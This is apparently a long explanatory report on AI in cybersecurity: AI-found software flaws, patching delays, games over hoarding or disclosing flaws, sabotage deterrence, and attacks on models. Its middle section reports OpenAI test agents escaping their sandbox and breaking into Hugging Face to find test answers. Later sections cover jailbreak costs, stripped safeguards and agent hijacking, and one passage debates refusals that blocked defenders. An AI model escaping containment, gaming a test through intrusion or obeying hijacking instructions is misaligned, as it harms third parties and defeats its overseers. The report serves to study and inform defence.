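AI speeds up the first step, finding flaws, the most. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several companies said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast with Mythos Preview. Models can also help confirm a flaw by writing a program that triggers it, and they can draft patches. But a person usually has to check that the flaw matters and that the patch doesn't break anything else, and few people are available to do this. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that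 in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

AI helps least with installing updates. A browser can update itself overnight, but some devices never get updates, and a hospital may have to test an update first and take equipment out of use to install it.

Researchers usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days after finding it. If a patch comes out in that time, they keep the flaw secret until about 45 days after the patch to give users time to update. But attackers can often work out the flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code. An attacker whose model is too weak to find a flaw may therefore still be able to exploit it on unpatched systems.

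### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let selected organisations search their own software for flaws with Mythos Preview before others had an equally capable model. It started with about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and by early June Anthropic had extended access to about 200 organisations. At the launch, Anthropic claimed the model had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

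In May Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It gave few details, because most of the flaws still had no patch. The best-supported figure came from Mozilla, which maintains Firefox and so was well placed to judge which reports were real. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two browser versions earlier.

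Anthropic also ran its own scans of open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the company's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) published newer figures in November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
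| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. The backlog tripled.

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic hired these firms, and it counts a flaw as confirmed even if the maintainer already knew about it or doesn't think it worth fixing. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 flaws to maintainers after such a review, so up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws may still have been unreported. It sent its other 3,225 reports without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

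There is good outside evidence that many of the flaws are real. Public vulnerability databases list patched flaws that the project found in the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database, and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. The evidence that the flaws are as serious as Anthropic suggested is weaker. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

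Garrity also found that in September Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed only 202. The ledger may have been out of date, since Anthropic had updated it only twice, both times in bulk. In another case, the maintainer of the download tool curl received five reports from Mythos and judged that only one described a real vulnerability.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Government tests show that Mythos was far ahead of open-weight models at building exploits, which is a different skill from finding flaws.

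### Daybreak

OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May in response to Glasswing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. Glasswing began with one model and a short list of partners, while any organisation or individual can apply to Daybreak. OpenAI checks applicants' identity, monitors their use and makes them promise to work only on systems they have permission to test.

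OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access introduced in August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that block some security work. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95% of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% with the filters and 2% without them, so nearly all of its refusals came from its training rather than the filters.

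OpenAI said in June that its scanning tool, Codex Security, had covered more than 30,000 codebases since March. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI's software had classed another 500,000 as fixed. These totals are far larger than Anthropic's for open-source software, but they come from an automated tool that customers run on their own code, and no outside firm confirmed them.

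Patch the Planet, another part of Daybreak, pays security researchers to help open-source maintainers. The researchers check reports and remove duplicates before maintainers see them, then help write the patches. In the first week, the security company Trail of Bits worked with 19 projects and raised 51 issues, of which maintainers fixed 19. OpenAI says it has since committed $1 billion to help frontline defenders use Daybreak.

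Anthropic also promised, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, to shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. But in October it began offering free scans to open-source projects, and no person reviews the reports before the maintainers get them. That leaves more of the checking to maintainers, who are already short of time.

### How many systems are still exposed when the window closes?

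Suppose that a patch is available at once, and that every h months, users install it on half of the systems that still lack it. After a lag of L months, the share of systems still exposed is

2^(−L/h).

If h is 2, 25% of systems are still exposed after four months and about 9% after seven. If h is 4, the shares are 50% and 30%.

Nobody can install a patch before it exists. If the maintainer needs d months to publish one, the share still exposed becomes

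2^(−(L − d)/h),

as long as L is at least d. Before then, every system is exposed.

| Time until the patch exists | Time for half the remaining systems to install it | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| None | 4 months | 50% | 30% |
| Two weeks | 2 months | 30% | 11% |
| Two weeks | 4 months | 55% | 32% |
| Three months | 2 months | 71% | 25% |
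| Three months | 4 months | 84% | 50% |

By this formula, publishing a patch one month sooner protects as many systems as an extra month of lag would. Governments and closed developers have tried to lengthen the lag by restricting chips and distillation, but paying people to write patches could reduce exposure as much.

The two-week delay in the table is the average time that maintainers took to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. This average makes patching look faster than it is, because it can include only flaws that already have a patch. When Anthropic published the figure in May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported.

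The November figures suggest a much longer delay. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known by 2 November were for those flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them after more than five months. At that pace, patching half would take about seven months, and users would still need to install the patches. The true pace for these flaws was probably slower, since some of the patches must have been for later reports. But some of the reports were probably false alarms that needed no patch, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers published without announcing them.

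Even with plenty of help, a difficult repair can take months. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, from 21 October, describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif had found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. If open-weight models could find such a flaw after four months, website owners would have two months left to install the patch. With h at 2, half of the sites would still be exposed at the end of that time. But before the flaws became public, companies such as Cloudflare helped prepare protections that can shield unpatched sites.

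Companies can patch their own code faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic scanning tool, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic explains that these customers did not have to report the flaws to volunteers and wait for a reply. Browser makers can also install updates on their users' computers automatically, so for browsers h is probably closer to weeks than months.

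The formula assumes that users keep installing the patch at a steady rate. But careful organisations tend to update early while neglected devices stay unpatched, so each extra month protects fewer systems. Even a small share of unpatched machines can be enough for an attacker. If a company has 20 machines and each has an independent 9% chance of lacking the patch, there is about an 85% chance that at least one is vulnerable.

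### When does the window close?

In June, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute said open-source models might be only five to seven months behind leading systems and could soon have abilities like those of Mythos (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). A lag of that length, counted from Mythos Preview's launch, would have ended between September and November. No open-weight model is known to have matched Mythos Preview by then, so defenders have probably had longer to prepare for its most advanced abilities than Strait's estimate implied.

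Defenders may have no lead time on easier flaws. In one independent test, all eight open-source models identified a flaw that Anthropic had used to publicise Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw can be much easier than searching a whole program for it, so the test does not show that those models would have found it unaided. But Anthropic says that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

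Keeping a model private does not keep the flaws it finds secret, because other people find the same flaws independently. The security company Wiz discovered both of the PHP flaws that OpenAI's partners were working on. Garrity counted 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them.

Attackers can also use closed models. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters within days of its release, and a few unauthorised users reportedly got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Open-weight models matter most to attackers who can't get past a closed model's filters or access limits, or who don't want a developer to see their requests.

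At least one recorded attack has used an open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that sent written instructions to one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which turned them into commands for gathering information and documents from infected computers. The model did a routine part of the attack and found no new flaws. The attackers used a copy hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut them off.

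Records will tend to miss attacks that use private copies of open-weight models. Closed developers can study suspicious requests on their own services and publish what they find, but only the attacker sees requests to a model running on their own computer. Investigators may also be unable to identify the model afterwards. When Hugging Face first reported the attack on its systems in July 2026, it could not tell whether the attacker had used a closed or an open-weight model.

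### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

The attackers were OpenAI's test agents. OpenAI was running them without its customer safeguards to measure how well its models could exploit vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to look for solutions to the test. According to OpenAI's incident report, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

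The agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code. According to Hugging Face's later account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, noticed the break-in. Staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. They first sent it to closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that those models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

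Staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the stolen passwords and other secrets in the log outside the company. They still did not know who had attacked them. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests four days later.

OpenAI could have found out sooner. On 27 June a security alert had led its staff to agents misusing an internal system during the same kind of test, but the staff let the test continue. The agents also showed why installing patches matters, even at a leading AI company. On 19 July they took control of a machine inside OpenAI through a Linux flaw that was already public.

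The case shows that safeguards can block defenders in an emergency, because a request to explain an attack can look like a request to carry one out. It also shows that a model can help without being the best available. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, but it could read the log and did not refuse.

One case cannot show how often this happens, or whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face had its own servers and staff who knew how to run large models, which many victims would not have. GLM-5.2 helped explain the attack, but a different system detected it. A closed model with fewer restrictions might have done the same job, since Anthropic and OpenAI already ran programmes for approved security workers. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised other defenders to choose a model they can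 run themselves and check it before they need it.

In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) stresses that an American model attacked an American company, Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to defend itself. If Washington had already banned the use of Chinese weights, as some Chinese developers later feared it would, Hugging Face would have had to find an alternative.

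### Should a few defenders go first, or everyone?

Anthropic argues that access should be restricted because attackers would also use a widely available model. In May it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Giving the model first to the organisations that maintain the most important software can protect many others, because a patch to a widely used program helps everyone who installs it.

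However, those organisations cannot repair everything, because banks and hospitals have their own software and settings that no Glasswing partner sees. OpenAI argues that defensive abilities should not be concentrated among a few. Anthropic's figures for Claude Security also support giving more companies access, since its customers quickly patched their own code with a model anyone could buy. Both companies sell these tools, so they also profit from wider access.

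Wider access would do less for open-source software, which is short of people to check and repair flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to trying to agree on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large number of reports. If thousands of strangers had the same model, nobody could enforce such an agreement, and many people would report the same flaws.

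Supporters of open-weight models argue that restrictions mostly hurt honest users. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, used the Hugging Face case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) to argue that open models make defence easier. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports David Sacks's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. Refusals clearly hinder defenders, but a model that never refuses is just as useful to an attacker. The argument therefore depends on defenders gaining more than attackers do, which these examples cannot show.

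Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more may depend on the task. Analysing a log or patching one's own code helps defenders far more than attackers, so there is little reason to limit these uses to a few organisations. Building a working exploit helps attackers much more directly, although defenders sometimes need one to prove that a flaw is serious. Daybreak's two levels roughly follow this division. Approval in advance could have prevented the refusals Hugging Face encountered, and it suits small organisations that cannot run their own large model. But these organisations would still depend on the provider and its government, as did the defenders who lost access to Mythos 5 in June.

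## Does it pay to hoard software flaws, disclose them or use them first?

Keeping a software flaw secret is most useful when nobody else is likely to find it. Studies from 2017 suggest that this used to be fairly unlikely, with other people finding only about 6% to 22% of serious flaws within a year. AI models that anyone can run could raise that share considerably, which would give defenders more reason to report a flaw at once and attackers more reason to use it early. The size of this effect is uncertain because researchers have mainly tested whether models can find known flaws.

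### Reporting a flaw or keeping it

Suppose an intelligence agency finds a zero-day in a widely used operating system. If it reports the flaw, the software's maker can publish a patch that protects the agency's own country and everyone else, including its rivals. If the agency hoards the flaw, it can later use it to spy on a rival or sabotage its computers. But hospitals and banks at home probably run the same software, and they stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

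A company or independent researcher who finds a flaw can sell it or report it, sometimes for a reward from the software's maker. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cited reports that the most valuable zero-day exploits sold for over $100,000 and that the American government was the biggest buyer. Malicious buyers almost always offer more than the maker does, according to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017).

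### The stockpiling game

*Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models the choice as a game between two rival states that use the same software. State 1 finds a flaw first with probability p and state 2 with probability 1 − p, and these probabilities represent their relative skill. The finder either reports the flaw, which gets it patched at once, or stockpiles it. If it stockpiles the flaw, its rival may find it too, with a probability equal to the rival's skill, and then has the same choice. A state that finds a flaw cannot tell whether its rival already has it, so it needs one policy for both cases.

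The payoffs depend on who ends up holding the flaw:

- If either state reports it, both get 0.
- If only one state holds it, that state gets 1 − δ and its rival gets −1 − δ.
- If both hold it, each gets −δ.

The 1 stands for the military advantage of holding a flaw that the rival lacks. The δ, which lies between 0 and 1, stands for the harm that criminals and others do to each state's public while the flaw is unpatched.

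For two equally skilled states and δ = 0.2, the average payoffs are as follows, with state 1's first:

| | State 2 reports | State 2 stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 reports | 0, 0 | −0.3, 0.2 |
| State 1 stockpiles | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

Each state gets more by stockpiling, whatever the other does. They therefore both stockpile and get −0.2 each, although both would be better off if they could trust each other to report.

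If state 2 stockpiles, state 1 prefers to stockpile as well as long as

p²(1 − δ) ≥ 2p(1 − p)δ.

The left side of state 1's condition is its expected gain from flaws that only it finds. The right side is the expected harm from flaws that both states find and neither reports. Swapping p and 1 − p gives the condition for state 2. Equally skilled states both stockpile if δ is at most 1/3.

When δ is higher, one state reports and the other stockpiles. At δ = 0.5, a state whose rival stockpiles loses 0.375 on average by reporting and 0.5 by stockpiling, so it reports. The less skilled state switches to reporting at a lower δ. With p = 0.7, state 2 starts to report when δ passes about 0.18, while state 1 would keep stockpiling against a stockpiling rival until δ reached 0.54.

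An outcome in which both states report the flaws they find is stable only if δ = 1. If a rival always reports, a state that finds a flaw risks little by keeping it. Either the rival finds the flaw and gets it patched, or the rival never finds it and the state has an advantage.

Moore and colleagues also give the chance of rediscovery its own value, r, which no longer depends on skill. For equally skilled states, their payoffs imply that both stockpile if

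δ ≤ (1 − r) / (1 + r).

At r = 0.1, both states stockpile flaws unless δ exceeds 0.82. That limit falls to 0.33 at r = 0.5 and 0.05 at r = 0.9. Above the limit, one state still stockpiles, but this does less harm as r rises because the other state finds and reports most of the same flaws. At r = 0.9, 95% of the flaws that either state finds would get patched. Flaw-finding models that anyone can use should favour reporting by raising both r and δ. They should raise δ because criminals can use them too.

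A second game in the same paper adds attacks. The state that strikes first gains 1 and the victim loses 1. If both states hold the flaw, state 1 strikes first with probability q. Mutual reporting is never stable in this game, and evenly matched states both prepare to attack. A state that expects to strike first always prefers to attack, however unskilled it is. A state that is slow to strike may prefer to report, because a flaw that both sides hold is more likely to hurt it than to help it. A higher chance of rediscovery makes reporting more attractive in this game too.

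Both games leave out retaliation and escalation, include only two states and assume that every attack works. They also assume that once a flaw is reported, everyone is patched immediately. But users take months to install patches, so a state can report a flaw and still exploit it against targets that are slow to update. An attacker therefore loses less by reporting a flaw than it would in the games, and the public gains less protection.

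### When to use a hoarded flaw

Axelrod and Iliev ask when an attacker should use a flaw it has kept. The attacker knows how much is at stake this year, but only how likely different stakes are in later years. It sets a threshold T and uses the flaw whenever the stakes, s, are at least T. The value of the flaw is

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV.

G(T) is the average gain when the attacker uses the flaw, and w is a discount factor that makes next year's gains count for less. "Stealth", S, is the chance that the flaw will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. "Persistence", P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone. Solving for V gives

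V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

Suppose that the stakes each year are 1 or 10 with equal chance, w is 0.9 and S is 0.2. An attacker who uses the flaw whatever the stakes gains 5.5 on average each time, which makes the flaw worth 5.5 / 0.82, or 6.7. The value of waiting for stakes of 10 depends on P:

| Chance that an unused flaw survives the year (P) | Value if the attacker waits for high stakes | Value if the attacker uses it at once |
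|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.37 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 6.7 |

In this example, using a flaw early is better than waiting only if an unused flaw has more than a 63% chance of becoming useless within a year. Attackers should be more patient if rare events matter more. If the high stakes were 100 instead of 10, waiting would be better for any P above 0.22. When the stakes never change, as for a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, it is best to use the flaw immediately and keep using it for as long as it works.

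Stealth has the opposite effect to persistence. If S fell from 0.2 to 0.1 in the original example, the break-even value of P would fall from 0.37 to 0.28, because an attacker who expects to lose the flaw by using it should save it for something important. If AI leads more people to search for flaws, P falls and attackers should strike sooner, but if it also helps victims notice and investigate break-ins, S falls too, which is a reason to wait.

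Axelrod and Iliev apply the formula to Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. The worm relied on four zero-days, so it probably had low persistence, but it went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were high, and the attackers apparently used the worm as soon as they could, as the formula predicts. This is weak support for the formula, because Axelrod and Iliev judged persistence, stealth and stakes after they knew what had happened.

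Their prediction about the market for exploits is more relevant to AI. They expected that more effort to find flaws would shorten the life of each hoarded flaw, lead owners to use it sooner and lower its price. Open-weight models that find flaws should have the same effects. The formula also treats each flaw separately, but an attacker whose model finds hundreds has less reason to save any one of them.

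### How often did people find the same flaws?

The best-known estimates of how often other people find the same flaw come from before AI models could find flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, using data from a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits for them. Other people found and disclosed about 0.9% of the flaws within 90 days, 5.8% within a year and 40% over the whole 14 years.

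Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after someone found the flaw, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. If exploits stop working at a steady rate, that average means about 87% of those working at the start of a year still work at the end of it. Building a working exploit took a median of 22 days, so attackers had plenty of time to use one.

Herr and colleagues found higher rates of rediscovery. They examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two parties had reported it. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. Only two of the 57 OpenSSL flaws were rediscovered.

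In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged errors in their first version soon after its publication. Some of the duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automatic tests or from the same person reporting a flaw twice. They made slightly lower estimates of the rates for Chrome and Firefox and withdrew a calculation about the National Security Agency's stockpile.

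The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart compared a private collection of flaws with flaws that became public. They suggest that people who build exploits and people who report flaws look for different flaws and use different methods. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports, which probably favours flaws that are easy to find. However, their count misses later discoveries, because people seldom report a flaw again once a patch is out.

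Neither study shows how often one spy agency finds the flaws that another is hoarding. When the National Security Agency's hacking tools leaked, others had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak, but Herr and colleagues warn that five flaws are weak evidence about a whole stockpile.

On these figures, hoarding is usually the better choice for an attacker. In the stockpiling game, two equally skilled states both stockpile unless δ exceeds a limit, which falls from 0.89 to 0.64 as r rises from 0.06 to 0.22. In the timing example, a flaw's yearly chance of survival is at least 78%, well above the break-even point of 37%, so the attacker does better to wait.

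### Do AI models find the same flaws?

*HoF-Bench* (2026) provides some of the first direct evidence on rediscovery by AI. It took real flaws that AI systems had found and gave the vulnerable source code to ten other models, five open-weight and five cheap closed ones. A model got credit only for identifying the same flaw, not for reporting a similar problem in the same file.

Together, the models found most of the flaws, but no single scan did. Four scans with one model found about 12 to 20 more flaws than one scan. Four scans split among different models found even more, because the models did not all miss the same flaws.

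The chance of rediscovery therefore depends heavily on how many people are looking and how many models they use. If a single scan had a 20% chance of finding a given flaw, four independent scans would have a 59% chance and twenty a 99% chance. Real scans are not independent, because a model tends to miss the same flaws each time, but this matters less when many different open-weight models are available.

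These results may overstate the danger to hoarded flaws in general. An AI system had already found every flaw in the test, while a state's stockpile may include flaws that took human experts months to find. The test also had a known answer to check against, but an attacker who scans new code has to separate real flaws from false alarms without one.

*QuiLL* (2025), an earlier test on publicly known flaws, found more overlap between models. Nearly all the models correctly explained certain flaws, and none could explain certain others. The models' training data may have included some of these flaws, which would make the test overstate the overlap on new ones.

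If new flaws follow the same pattern, those that most models can find will soon be worthless to whoever hoards them, while those that all models miss could stay useful for years. Open-weight models make it easy to tell the two apart, because a state can run them privately on the software and see which of its hoarded flaws they find. It could then report those flaws or use them quickly, and keep the rest.

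Rediscovery alone also does not make a flaw useless, because maintainers patch flaws far more slowly than AI models find them. Until patching speeds up, a hoarded flaw's chance of surviving will fall more slowly than its chance of being rediscovered rises. In the meantime, more searching could help attackers, because more people would know about flaws that still work.

### American and Chinese rules on flaws

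US officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a flaw that government agencies know about or keep it secret. Under a charter the White House published in November 2017, intelligence, military and civilian agencies review these flaws together, and the National Security Agency provides the secretariat. The agencies weigh a flaw's value for spying and law enforcement against the danger to the public, which depends partly on how likely someone else is to find it.

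Outsiders cannot judge how well the process works, because the government reveals little about the number or type of flaws it keeps. Herr and colleagues argued in 2017 that officials should reconsider their standards for disclosure, given how often others rediscover the same flaws and the risk that they will be stolen. One of the tools leaked from the National Security Agency made the WannaCry worm possible.

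Officials have reason to review old decisions as well as new ones, because an open-weight model may now be able to find a flaw that was safe to keep secret in 2024. The process does not cover the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have found unless the government learns of them, and those companies follow their own disclosure policies.

Since September 2021, China has legally required makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also forbid people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

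The Chinese state can therefore learn about many flaws before a patch exists. In the stockpiling game, reporting a flaw leaves neither side with an advantage. But if an American agency reports a flaw to a company that sells its product in China, the Chinese government may know about it within days and could use it until users install the patch. This makes reporting less attractive to the United States. It also makes hoarding less secure, because the Chinese state learns of every flaw that such a company finds itself and reports as the rules require.

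### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A state could also hoard software flaws to threaten a rival's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence could disable the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or physical attacks. If every major power expects this response, none has much to gain from starting such a project.

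The paper denies that it is calling for attacks. It presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between major powers, because states already have the means and the motive to threaten one another's projects. It describes MAIM as less aggressive than proposals for one country to seize a monopoly through superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that MAIM also differs from an arms race because each side slows the other down.

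Publishing a model's weights weakens the threat of sabotage. A state can sabotage a project that depends on a few large data centres, but destroying them would not remove the copies that others have downloaded and can train further. A state that fears a particular release therefore has a reason to strike before the weights are published, when it knows least about what the model can do.

For now this problem is limited, because making an open-weight model far more capable would still require a very large data centre, which a rival could threaten. The problem would grow if training needed much less computing power.

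Publication can also reduce the motive for sabotage. States might attack an AI project because they fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage or that the AI itself will cause a catastrophe. A model that everyone can download gives no country a decisive advantage, but it does not reduce the danger of a catastrophe.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM could become unstable. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, a more violent means of deterrence. AI that finds and fixes flaws could bring this about by making data centres harder to break into.

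Cyberattacks also make a poor threat because a state cannot prove that it has a working exploit without helping its rival to find and fix the flaw, whereas a nuclear power can show its missiles and still use them. Supporters of MAIM could reply that a rival only needs to know that large data centres depend on so much software, equipment and staff that some weakness is likely.

Even a successful attack may not achieve much. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about six months. A similar delay to the leading AI developer would let its closest competitors overtake it and many open-weight developers catch up. A state that wanted to prevent superintelligence would therefore have to sabotage several projects repeatedly. A delay might still be enough if the state needed the time to negotiate.

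There is also a risk that a victim will blame the wrong party, because it may not know at first who attacked it, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. If an AI system accidentally attacked a leading developer during a diplomatic crisis, the developer's government could mistake the attack for deliberate sabotage and retaliate before anyone found the cause.

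## Who can attack the models themselves, and who can repair them?

Testers have got past the safeguards of both open-weight and closed models. The developer of a closed model can repair it for every customer at once, while old copies of an open-weight model keep their flaws. Outsiders can search open weights for hidden behaviour, but nobody has shown a reliable way to find it in the largest models. By August 2026, no one had publicly documented a deliberately planted flaw in a major Chinese model, although some of these models write less secure code for certain users.

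### Four kinds of flaw

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model by wording a request so that it gets past the model's safeguards. In agent hijacking, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email or web page. When the user's AI agent, a model that can use software by itself, reads the page or email, it follows the hidden instructions instead of the user's.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or date. A tampered copy is a model that someone has altered after release and passed on.

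| Flaw | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Works for anyone with an account until the developer blocks it for all of them | Attackers can remove the safeguards instead, and nobody can restore them |
| Agent hijacking | One attack may work on every customer's agent, but the developer can update them all | Attackers can practise in private, and each user has to install improvements |
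| Backdoor | Outsiders can test only the model's replies, but the developer can remove the flaw everywhere | Anyone can examine the weights, but each copy keeps the flaw until its user replaces it |
| Tampered copy | An attacker has to break into the developer's or a partner's systems | Anyone can publish an altered copy, but users can compare it with the original file |

### What does a jailbreak cost?

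FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, compared the safeguards of four closed models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and used software to recombine them. According to its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. It tried them on harmful requests about cyberattacks, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one of these fields.

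Finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost over $14,000.

These prices assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and little skill. On some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 is only a lower limit on the cost of a random search. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to about 3 in 1,000 could still work.

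Every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known type that other developers already defend against, so SpaceXAI and Google could repair their models for all users. They may choose not to. Anthropic had already repaired Fable 5, which returned with a stricter filter four weeks before FAR.AI published its results.

Good safeguards mostly delay attackers. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported a 100% success rate in breaking every system tested, but the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). The delay helps the developer of a closed model, who can notice a long series of attempts and close the account.

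An attacker with an open-weight model can remove its safeguards instead of using a jailbreak. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards people had deliberately removed (Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). Tests of an open-weight model's refusals therefore measure only how the unaltered model responds.

On that measure, Chinese open-weight models vary widely. In September 2025 CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak. The model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). FAR.AI reported similarly poor results for a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in May 2026 (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, *Security Stress Test*, 2026).

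Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first unmodified and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. Even with the jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and its replies tended to become less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

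The model's refusals depended heavily on the wording of the request. It helped with every exploit-building task that stated no malicious purpose. The non-profit SaferAI likewise found that it refused none of a set of tasks on cyberattacks and biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

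Part of the difference comes from filters outside the model. CAISI tested the American closed models with the filters that ordinary customers get, and GLM-5.2 without any, because people run it that way on their own machines. A company can add its own filter, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight one released by Mistral. This helps the company control what its staff or customers do with a model, but an attacker would leave the filter out.

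### Agents that obey the wrong person

CAISI's September 2025 tests also covered agent hijacking. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as those running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

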